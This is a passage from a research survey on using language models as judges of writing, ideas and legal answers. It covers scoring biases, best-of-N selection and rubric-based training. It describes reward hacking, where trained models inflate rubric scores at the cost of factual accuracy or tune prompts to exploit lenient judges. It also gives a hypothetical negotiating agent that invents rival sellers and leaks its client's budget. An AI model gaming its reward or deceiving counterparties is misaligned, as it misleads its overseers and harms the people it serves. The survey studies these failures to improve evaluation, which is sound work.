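Rewording the questions changed the scores a lot, even though the criteria stayed the same. Claude's ratings before and after the rewording correlated at .33 for fluency and .36 for elaboration. DeepSeek-V3's originality ratings were more consistent, at .64. When a judge's ratings depend this much on wording, they can closely match another rater's only if the chosen wording happens to produce a match.

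A much simpler method did better on elaboration. Modarres and colleagues counted the different words in each text, excluding common ones such as "the" and "and", and this count correlated with people's elaboration ratings at .67. It clearly beat Claude on the human-written texts. Since readers' elaboration ratings depend so much on how many different words a text uses, a judge model's agreement with them is weak evidence that it can recognise literary quality. Simple measures are less useful for creativity itself. In the study of Reddit stories, an index of how many of a text's phrases already appear on the web correlated with readers' creativity ratings at only .07.

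### Chinese greetings and science fiction

The results look much better for festive greetings, such as messages for the Chinese New Year. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a judge from several agents. One finds good greetings as examples, one argues for the new greeting, one argues against it, one reaches a verdict and one reviews the verdict. Human evaluators also scored the greetings from 1 to 3 on a rubric. Language and creativity each counted for 30% of the score, and emotion, cultural fit and richness made up the rest. A greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2. The agents agreed with the evaluators on 80% to 87% of greetings, depending on which system had written them.

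How much this agreement shows depends on the pass rates. For common occasions, the human evaluators passed 93% of DeepSeek-V3's greetings and the agents passed 91%, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. An agreement of 87% would then mean a kappa of only about .12, and 80% would be worse than chance. GPT-4o's greetings passed about half the time, so the same 87% would mean a kappa of .74. The agents may therefore be good at rejecting poor greetings but unable to pick the better of two good ones.

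In another test, the agents classified 2,000 greetings, half of them good and half bad, with 87.6% accuracy. Chance can't explain this result, but the labels came from how often people had clicked on and copied each greeting, so the test measured popularity. The judge's severity depended on how its designers had arranged the debate. It passed practically everything when the researchers removed the agent that argues against a greeting, and recognised only 7% of the good greetings when they removed the agent that argues in favour.

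*LLM Review* (Li, Song et al., 2026) reports the strongest agreement between a judge model and human readers on stories. Groups of agents built on a small Llama model wrote science fiction stories of about 300 words, and nine students rated each story on scientific concepts, logic, characters, world-building and ethical themes. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the students' average at .61 to .69 and were neither higher nor lower overall.

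The two studies measured agreement differently, so these correlations can't be compared directly with the much lower ones for the Reddit stories. If we again assume that one reader's rating has a reliability of .30, a judge that correlates at .65 with the average of nine readers would correlate at about .51 with the average of 2.2 readers, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about .34. By this estimate, GPT-4o's results are close to Llama's .31 for elaboration. The criteria GPT-4o judged were also more like elaboration than surprise, since a reader can point to the passages that build a world or develop an ethical theme. None of the five criteria was directly about whether the story was original.

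Training a judge on literature may help. Modarres and colleagues cite LitBench (Fein and colleagues, 2026), a collection of story comparisons, as evidence that specially trained models can predict readers' preferences better than off-the-shelf judges. But a trained judge learns the taste of the people who supplied its training data, so it may not suit a different audience.

### Research ideas and a stronger judge

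Research ideas also have to be new and valuable, and evaluators have tested more recent judges on them. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to rate 72 AI-generated ideas for AI research. On average over six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness, the experts' ratings correlated with each other at .57. GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated with theirs at .59, while the weakest of the five judges, Qwen3.8-27B, reached .43. Agreement was lowest on soundness for both the experts and the judges.

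If .59 is the correlation with individual experts, GPT-6 Astra did as well as another expert would have. If it is the correlation with the three experts' average, a fourth expert would probably have reached about .67, and GPT-6 Astra did somewhat worse than that. With 72 ideas, a correlation of .59 on any one quality has a 95% confidence interval from about .42 to .72, so the small lead over the experts could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra had also generated all 72 ideas. That may not have raised its correlation with the experts, but the result doesn't show how well it judges ideas from people or other models.

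Another of the researchers' tests shows that a judge may mistake detail for quality. They had agents expand short descriptions of ideas into full research plans without changing the core ideas. Two judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rated both versions. For one set of ideas, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while importance scores fell slightly. A fuller plan may contain better arguments, so the rise isn't necessarily an error. But an evaluator comparing ideas has to make sure that the descriptions are equally detailed.

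*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result with an older judge model. Two people judged pairs of research proposals and agreed on which was more original 86.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 agreed with people only 72.4% of the time, although it could consult the closest published papers. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30 comparisons, so the gap is uncertain.

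### Why the results differ

The main results are hard to compare directly because the studies used different judges, statistics and numbers of human raters per text.

| Material | Judge | Agreement with people | Raters per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | Llama 3.3 70B | τ = .31 for elaboration, .23 for creativity, .01 for surprise | About 2 |
| Persian sentences by people | Seven models from 2025 | ρ = .40 for originality, .07 for attractiveness | 5 |
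| Chinese greetings | Several cooperating agents | 80% to 87% on pass or fail | Several |
| Science fiction by one small model | GPT-4o | *r* = .61 to .69 | 9 |
| AI research ideas | GPT-6 Astra | *r* = .59 | 3 |
| Research proposals | GPT-5.1 | 72.4% on originality | 2 |

The most consistent pattern is that judges do better on qualities that are evident in the text, such as detail or world-building, than on those that depend on the reader's reaction, such as surprise or attraction. Genre matters for the same reason. Most people know the rules for a New Year greeting, and a bad one breaks them, but a good story may succeed by breaking familiar rules.

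The range of quality in a sample can change a judge's correlation with true quality even if the judge stays equally accurate. Suppose the correlation is .60 on a set of texts that runs from terrible to excellent. If an evaluator keeps only texts from the middle, halving the standard deviation of quality while the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about .35. Ranking the best few systems on a leaderboard is similarly hard because their quality also falls within a narrow range.

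Testing a judge on a mixture of human and AI texts can make it look better or worse than it is. A judge could have done well on the film plots just by recognising machine prose, because the machine-written plots counted as uncreative. On the Reddit stories, the judge's preference for AI writing made it disagree with readers. A leaderboard ranks only AI systems, so evaluators should check its judge on AI-written texts alone. On the AI-written Persian texts alone, the judges' agreement with people about overall creativity fell from .34 to .20.

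Stronger judges may do better, since agreement with experts rose with the strength of the model in the study of research ideas. The fiction studies report no comparable result, and even GPT-5, the newest judge they used, had trouble with attractiveness. Judges are also largely untested on long works, and one that rates 300-word stories well may still be unable to tell whether the ending of a novel justifies the 400 pages before it.

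### Whose taste is the standard?

These studies compared judge models with students, company evaluators, AI researchers and people who chose to rate stories online. A judge model could agree perfectly with one of these groups and still disagree with another. The psychologist Teresa Amabile showed in 1982 that expert readers can agree closely when they rank poems and prose, so literary judgement isn't arbitrary. But other readers may not share the experts' taste, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that professional writers might have judged the science fiction in their study differently from the students.

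Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested how far expert and lay taste differ in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). AI systems and writers with graduate training imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and trained writers and lay readers compared the results without knowing which were which. When the AI systems worked from prompts alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations, while the lay readers' verdicts were mixed. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the trained writers preferred the AI texts, and lay readers also shifted towards them.

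The experts' first verdict therefore wasn't a fixed objection to machine writing, but it does mean that the choice of readers can decide a comparison. The two groups differed on models that had only been prompted, which are the kind most leaderboards test. A judge that matched one group there would have misrepresented the other.

Readers also differ within each group. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended requests. Judge models' scores matched people's ratings less closely on answers that people disagreed about, even when the overall quality was similar. A single correlation for a whole benchmark can hide this, because good results on texts that everyone likes or dislikes can mask weaker results on the rest.

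### What an average hides

Suppose ten readers rate two stories from 1 to 5. Story A is pleasant, and five readers give it a 4 and five give it a 3. Story B is strange. Six love it and give it a 5, and four can't stand it and give it a 1.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Readers who gave a 5 | Readers who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Story B | 3.4 | 2.0 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

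Story A has the higher average, although nobody loved it and most readers preferred story B. A pairwise comparison would put story B first, but it wouldn't show how much the other four readers disliked that story. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things, but a single number doesn't show that the order depends on the measure used.

A small panel can't reliably detect this kind of disagreement. If 60% of readers love story B and 40% hate it, two readers chosen at random will both love it 36% of the time, both hate it 16% of the time and disagree 48% of the time. With about two ratings per story, as in the study of Reddit stories, story B could average 5, 3 or 1. The judge would look right or wrong depending on who happened to read the story.

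Evaluators could publish the spread of ratings and the share of readers who loved each text, which would show whether a system writes stories that some people love or stories that everyone tolerates. They could also test judges by asking them to predict how readers' opinions will divide, whereas the alternative annotator test rewards a judge for giving the average rating.

When the Thai bar examiners disagreed about a point the rule didn't address, the people responsible for the exam could decide which reading was right. Nobody has that authority over fiction, so an evaluator has to decide whom the writing is for. A company that sends one greeting to all its customers should choose the writer of story A. The editor of a literary magazine, whose readers can skip what they dislike, would probably do better with story B.

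## What besides quality raises a judge's score, and what happens when systems are trained on it?

Order, length, layout and authorship can all change a judge model's score while the quality stays the same. Readers can reasonably disagree about a strange story, but coming first in the prompt is no reason for it to score higher. An evaluator who compares finished systems can correct for some of these distortions. The distortions do more harm when a developer uses the score to choose between outputs or to train a system, because the process then favours whatever raises the score, even if it doesn't improve quality.

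### Order of presentation

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older families of open models make 9,312 comparisons, with every pair of answers shown in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random inconsistency alone can't produce a rate above 50%, because if a judge picks answer X with probability *p* each time, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most half. The judges must often have chosen an answer because of its position.

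Showing a judge two identical answers may not reveal position bias. In one test by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B called identical answers a tie all 40 times. But when two answers met the same requirements in different words, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs. A stricter prompt stopped a larger judge from stating any preference between such answers, but it also made the judge miss more real differences, as in the main experiment.

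Stronger judges show less position bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges and found that reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts by the smallest Qwen3 model but 12% to 15% of those by MiniMax's M2 models. That is still enough to decide a close comparison. Running both orders cancels the bias but turns each verdict that changes into a tie, so the evaluator also loses any real preference the judge had on that pair.

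### Length, layout and tone

A judge may learn to favour long answers from human preference data that favours them. The evidence on current judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdicts in 21 judges, but Yang, Hou and Yang found an effect when they added harmless padding to answers. Their measure of the bias was .55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about .13 for MiniMax's models. Both findings can be right, because extra length in ordinary answers is sometimes useful, while padding never is. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges but not in the fourth, Skywork, so evaluators need to test the judge they plan to use.

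Layout can affect a judge's score even when every word stays the same. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. They changed only the blank lines, spacing and indentation of texts, and separately had a model paraphrase them. On two of the three benchmarks with these tests, including one of student essays, the judges did worst on the layout changes. This is a reason to standardise layout before grading. But each test had only about ten texts and measured just whether scores changed, so the result doesn't show that judges reward neater texts.

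The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate, because removing a hedge also changes what a text claims. Such changes mostly didn't affect the scores that judges gave to edited scientific claims, so these judges failed to penalise overconfidence, which is different from rewarding it. But either failure benefits a system that sounds certain if readers like certainty.

### Text from the judge's own family

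In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges from all four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although no model judged its own text. The study measured this by comparing the support that the same answers got from their own family's judge and from the other three judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers got 49.7% and 42.1%, the same difference. Qwen wrote the best answers in the study and Yi the worst, so the simpler method of comparing one judge's support for different families' answers mixes favouritism with quality. That method made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, by 16 points, and the Yi judge look neutral.

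Familiarity may explain much of this. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or part of a word, and text from a judge's own family was, on average, about twice as predictable to it. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so another feature of the shared style could be responsible.

Newer judges still favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a November study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. PieArena's same-family test, by contrast, found small effects in both directions.

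*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises an objection to many measurements of self-preference. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer to a hard question because it can't work out the right one. The fair test is whether it would vote less often for an equally wrong answer from a similar model. Comparing different judges' scores for the same answer doesn't fully meet this objection, because a judge may repeat the mistake in its own answer when other judges don't. Both this inability and a preference for familiar style distort the ranking, but a correct reference answer can fix the first, while the second requires a different judge.

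### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether judge models grade less accurately when they don't know the answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. Six models answered these and 40 other questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers right or wrong. Judge models then had to pick the correct answer from pairs with one right and one wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) on questions it had answered correctly itself and on questions it had not.

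| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | .78 | .30 |
| Its own answer | .86 | .16 |
| An expert's answer | .92 | .83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged well mainly on questions it could answer correctly itself. Using its own answer as a reference made it worse on the other questions, because it then compared the candidates with a wrong answer. A reference written by an expert solved most of the problem, and with one, a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B could outperform GPT-4o without one. The expert reference also reduced the judges' tendency to pass their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, which suggests that some apparent favouritism comes from the judge's inability to answer the question correctly.

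Judge models did nearly as well with references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified as with references written by experts, but they did worse with subtly wrong references than with no reference at all. Krumdick and colleagues also checked 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

All these judges are now old, and a current model could answer many of the questions that GPT-4o couldn't. The problem remains in benchmarks, though, because their designers look for questions that the best models still get wrong. The judges were also tested on questions with unambiguous answers. Many legal tasks have no such answer, so a single reference may help less with them.

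### Leniency

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts on rubric items with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 wrongly gave credit on about 4% of items. GPT-4o-mini did so on 10% in medicine and 20% in science, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 37% in medicine and 31% in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly refused credit on only 1% to 1.5% of items, so nearly all its mistakes raised the answer's score.

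The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 wrongly credited items by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting only part of a compound requirement. An example would be crediting a clause that only sets a cap as one that "caps the total and excludes indirect losses". In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one, as the judges in the Korean legal study did. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as a strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. Stronger judges were less lenient here but not in the Korean study, so evaluators can't rely on switching to a stronger judge to fix leniency.

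Text written to influence a grader can also raise its score, and Nagl concludes that no rubric judge is yet robust against it.

### When the judge changes

Switching to a new judge changes the mix of these errors. Yang, Hou and Yang compared their eight judges with two outside ones, and none of the ten was best on all four test collections. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up clearly helped on two collections, but none of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a reliable gain.

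Even changing one setting can make a judge model better at judging one kind of text and worse at judging another. When Chen and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's built-in reasoning in their benchmark of long texts, its agreement with people's choices between pieces of creative writing rose from 62% to 64%, but on one of two tests with scientific surveys it fell from 57% to 39%.

A new judge is more likely to also change the ranking when the systems are close in quality. The four judges of the Brazilian exams ranked 23 systems almost identically, but those systems differed widely in quality. The average family effect in Awuni and colleagues' study was 6.7 points. Neighbouring systems in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a judge model, were typically about one point apart. The researchers didn't rerank that leaderboard, but a bias of this size could easily reorder it.

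A panel with judges from several model families can balance their favouritism. In the same study, the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. But a panel can't correct mistakes its members share. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only about 80.5% of the time if the errors correlate at .7.

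That correlation is realistic for repeated votes by one model. Yang, Hou and Yang estimated it at .66 to .71 for MiniMax's models and .94 or more for Qwen3's, and taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent. These were not the strongest models available, but results on the Thai bar essays suggest a similar limit, since 22 of 26 judge models favoured the same side of a dispute between examiners.

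### Picking the best of several outputs

Developers use judges to select outputs as well as to measure them. Suppose a system drafts an indemnity clause 16 times and a judge picks its favourite. Let *Q* be a draft's true quality and *S* its score, both in standard deviations from the average draft of that clause. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

*Q* = ρ*S* + error

where the error averages zero whatever the score. The expected quality of the judge's pick is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of *n* scores. For 16 drafts that maximum is 1.77, so a perfect judge gains 1.77 standard deviations of quality. A judge with ρ = .4 gains 0.71, and one with ρ = .16 gains 0.28. A perfect judge choosing from only three drafts would gain 0.85, more than the judge with ρ = .4 gets from 16.

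The winner's score is 1.77 above average in all these cases. A developer who reported that margin as the improvement would overstate the real gain by a factor of 2.5 at ρ = .4 and about six at ρ = .16.

A validation study can report a much higher correlation than a judge achieves among answers to the same prompt, which is the correlation that matters for choosing between them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at .47 overall but at only .27 within prompts. About three quarters of the variation in its scores came from differences between prompts, such as some being handled badly by all the models. Recognising those prompts raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to choose between answers to the same one.

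By the formula, a judge should capture a share ρ, here 27%, of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve. GPT-5 captured 21%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random choice. Ties were part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and scored both answers the same in two thirds of comparisons. When it compared pairs of answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain, against 21% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. However, some of those pairs were very easy, and the advantage of direct comparison was less consistent with four candidates.

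*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to find one good result among four to seven flawed ones than when they scored a single pair. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since more candidates give a judge more chances to be wrong.

### Why systematic errors are worse

The formula is optimistic because it assumes the judge's errors are noise that averages out. Suppose one memo in 100 contains an invented precedent that makes the argument look decisive, and the judge fails to detect it and gives that memo its top score. A firm that generates one memo has a 1% chance of submitting a fake precedent. If it generates 16 and submits the one the judge scores highest, the chance is about 15%, and with 100 memos it is about 63%. Average quality may still rise at first, even as fake precedents get through more often. Ordinary validation on randomly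 chosen memos would hardly reveal the problem, because the judge grades 99% of them properly.

A developer can also optimise a system's instructions. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues did this with LEXam's Swiss law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026). In each of six rounds, a judge criticised the answers, the answering model rewrote its own instructions in response, and the highest-scoring version was kept. The researchers used a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3, then tested the resulting instructions on 2,541 new questions.

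Every set of instructions raised the score from the judge it was tuned on by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. The difference appeared when the other judge graded the answers.

| Answering model | Tuned on lenient judge, gain with strict judge | Tuned on strict judge, gain with lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +7.2 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.5 | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.9 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +12.1 | +5.8 |

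For three of the four models, instructions tuned on the lenient judge scored higher with the strict judge than instructions tuned on the strict judge did. The strict judge's criticism had produced narrow rules that suited the practice questions, such as warnings about particular articles of the criminal code, while the lenient judge's feedback had produced general advice on how to structure an answer.

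Leniency may not be the cause, since there was only one lenient judge and one strict one. Gains that carry over to a second judge are better evidence of quality than gains with one, but no lawyer graded the answers, and both judges may reward the same tidy structure. Tuning one model on a panel of three judges didn't help either, since its score rose by 1.0 point with the lenient judge and fell by 0.8 with the strict one.

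### Training on a rubric

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a judge or verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a verifier where one exists, and can use a judge with a rubric for open-ended tasks.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the main evidence in favour of training on rubrics. They had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, usually from a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on these rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version beat training on a single overall score without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A generic rubric worked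 less well than rubrics written for each prompt.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may reflect that judge's biases. Those biases can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. The rewards available for open-ended work are all imperfect, but a rubric at least lets people inspect what the system is being trained to do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* adds that rubrics can help even when a verifier exists, because checking only the final answer misses bad reasoning that happened to reach the right one.

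To test how far such gains can be trusted, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of the same small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and regularly had the three leading models check the answers against the same rubrics. With the weak judge, the share of newly awarded credit that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, but kept rising under the strong one.

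Faults in the rubrics still caused problems with a better judge. When the three leading models judged with the rubric, they chose the medical model trained with the strong judge over the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they chose the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

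About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding faults or getting facts right. A model could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, and the number of false claims rose too. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on inclusion, so a higher score on it doesn't fully answer this criticism of rubric training.

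The judges without a rubric were also models, and no expert decided which verdict was right. A reader in a hurry might undervalue a complete answer. But the loss of factual correctness is hard to excuse in medicine and would be equally serious in a legal memo. Rubrics that heavily penalize false statements should reduce the problem, if the judge can detect those statements.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with newer small models. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers to separate test questions. In medicine, Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one's scores rose while the other's fell.

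One remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's items at each training step, so that no single item is rewarded at every step. In science, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50% to 57%, but stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%. Other methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises it during training in response to the model's errors.

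To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a signal other than the training score. One option is a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but only has to grade occasional samples. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In their runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the leading models' scores. It can show when a model has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but it can't detect that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

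## What can a written synthesis of outputs show that a score cannot?

A developer who reads a system's answers during training may notice that they are getting longer and less accurate while the score is still rising. Reading can reveal faults that nobody thought to put in the rubric, and sometimes their cause. In *qualitative synthesis*, someone does this systematically, reading many outputs or transcripts and describing in prose the strengths, failures and patterns that recur. Social scientists have long analysed interviews this way, and have found that readers easily see the patterns they expect.

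### Ten negotiations with the same average

Suppose an AI agent buys used desks for ten clients, with the same limits as in the earlier desk sale ($100 for the buyer and $60 for the seller). The transcripts show that the agent bargains inconsistently, although its clients' average share of the pie, 50%, suggests steady bargaining.

| Negotiation | Client's share | Did the seller ask for the budget? | What the agent did |
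|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | No | Invented a rival seller |
| 2 | 75% | No | Bargained honestly |
| 3 | 10% | Yes, at the start | Revealed the client's limit |
| 4 | 65% | Yes, after naming a price | Declined to answer |
| 5 | 80% | No | Invented a rival seller |
| 6 | 15% | Yes, at the start | Revealed the client's limit |
| 7 | 70% | No | Invented a rival seller |
| 8 | 65% | No | Bargained honestly |
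| 9 | 20% | Yes, at the start | Revealed the client's limit |
| 10 | 25% | Yes, at the start | Revealed the client's limit |

An evaluator with ten transcripts can read them all, but one with thousands would draw a random sample. The evaluator gives each passage that seems to matter a short label, called a *code*, such as "names the maximum" or "mentions another seller". The evaluator then groups related codes into a *theme*. For example, "names the maximum" and "says what the client can afford" both belong under "gives away the client's limit".

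Next, the evaluator looks for *negative cases*, which are transcripts that contradict the theme. If the first version of the theme is that the agent reveals the limit whenever a seller asks, negotiation 4 contradicts it. The seller there had already named a price, so perhaps the agent reveals the limit only when the seller asks before making an offer. One exception can't prove that explanation, but a developer can test it by changing when simulated sellers ask. The evaluator then reports the revised theme, the number of transcripts that fit it, the exception and a quotation from each case.

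In the four negotiations where the agent revealed the limit, clients got 17.5% on average. In the other six they got about 72%, and no client got close to 50%. A chart of the ten scores would have shown the two groups, but not what separated them. It would also have made the three invented sellers look like good bargaining. A judge model told to count lies, as in PieArena, would have caught the invented sellers, but only because someone had already decided to count lies.

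### From experts' reports to transcript tools

The system cards that AI companies publish with many new models often include written assessments by specialists who tried the model. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, objected that the qualitative reports on GPT-4 were ad hoc and required a lot of human reading. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write profiles of models instead. It read a model's answers in small batches and updated a list of about ten strengths and weaknesses after each batch. When it summarised all the answers in one pass, the result was too general.

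To test the profiles, the researchers gave another model the profiles of two systems and both systems' answers to three new questions, and asked it which profile went with which answers. It was right 62% to 75% of the time in seven academic subjects, where guessing would give 50%. But assuming that the stronger system had given the better answers worked 61% to 72% of the time, so the profiles added little in these subjects, although volunteers rated them above 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. Matching by answer quality, however, required an answer key, which a memo or a story doesn't have.

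*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looked for differences between two systems. GPT-4o read pairs of answers and proposed traits, such as "formal or friendly", and two other models scored new pairs on each trait. The method dropped any trait on which the two scoring models barely agreed or which didn't separate the systems. In one comparison, Llama 3 was funnier and used more bold type than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The traits predicted which system had written an answer with 80% accuracy, against 72% for a ready-made list of traits, but they predicted which answer users preferred no better than the list did.

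Newer tools are built for AI agents, whose transcripts can each run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). The British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates alone can hide important nuances. The institute has released a tool for reading transcripts, Inspect Scout, and its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that transcripts can show why an agent fails as well as how often. The research organisation Transluce offers a similar tool called Docent. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes one common use, in which a model answers the same question about every transcript and a separate step groups the answers.

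Transluce used Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents. According to its account on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, the newer model ran out of time on 49% of tasks and the older one on 29%. Transluce concludes that the drop came from time-outs and not from performance. The count is useful, but the conclusion is an interpretation, because finishing on time can be part of performance, as it is for a lawyer filing a brief by a deadline.

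A synthesis can also cover the reasons graders give. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how beliefs about authorship affect literary judgements, built a codebook from a close reading of evaluators' written reasons. Two people independently applied it to 98 pairs of rationales, each pair written by one evaluator comparing the same two texts under two conditions. Three language models then did the same coding and had to quote a phrase for every label. This design can show that an evaluator praised a passage as bold in one condition and criticised it as careless in the other, whereas a preference score would show only whether the evaluator's preference changed.

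### Can a model do the reading?

The best-documented attempt in negotiation is *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (Friedman, Cho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with 47 codes. They dropped lying, omission and extreme opening offers because a model can't recognise these without knowing the negotiators' private instructions. They eventually reduced the scheme to 19 codes and wrote 770 sentences to illustrate them. Given most of these sentences as examples in its prompt, Claude 2 coded the rest with 96% accuracy, but it matched the human coders only 30% of the time on four real transcripts. The speech in those transcripts was halting and ambiguous, and the human coders had used the surrounding conversation to interpret it.

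The researchers then gave the model five complete transcripts that people had coded. The match rose to 70%, and to 73% with Claude 3 Opus and other adjustments. They had also switched to a simpler scheme with 13 codes, which may explain some of the gain. On transcripts from two other negotiation exercises, the match was 65%.

When new coders reviewed 100 of the mismatches without knowing which code came from the model, they preferred the model's code in 68. From this, Friedman and colleagues estimate that the model was right 91% of the time (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.68). That assumes the code was correct whenever the model and the original coders agreed, so 91% is probably too high.

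*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on messages from three experiments, including 750 conversations from a bargaining game. One model and one research assistant agreed at an average kappa of .681, and two assistants agreed at .668. The models cost $185, while the assistants cost over $1,000 and took 67 hours.

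One bad failure was not visible in the average. In the bargaining game, two of the three players could split the money and leave out the third, and how often players discussed this was central to the original study. The assistants found such talk in 40% of the conversations and the models in only 20.5%, with a kappa of .462. The models had missed shorthand such as "50-50 me you?", which the assistants understood at once. Adding examples on which all the assistants agreed didn't help, but explaining the shorthand raised kappa to .758. Baranski and colleagues found the problem by reading the conversations on which models and assistants disagreed. They tested the fix on the same data, so it may work less well on new conversations.

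They also show why good agreement with people may not be enough. Suppose an assistant codes 90% of messages correctly, and a model that imitates the assistant gives the same code 82% of the time. The model is right about 76% of the time (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18). In their simulation, errors at this rate halved the apparent effect of a message on what the other player did. An evaluator who relied on such codes could wrongly dismiss an important theme as harmless.

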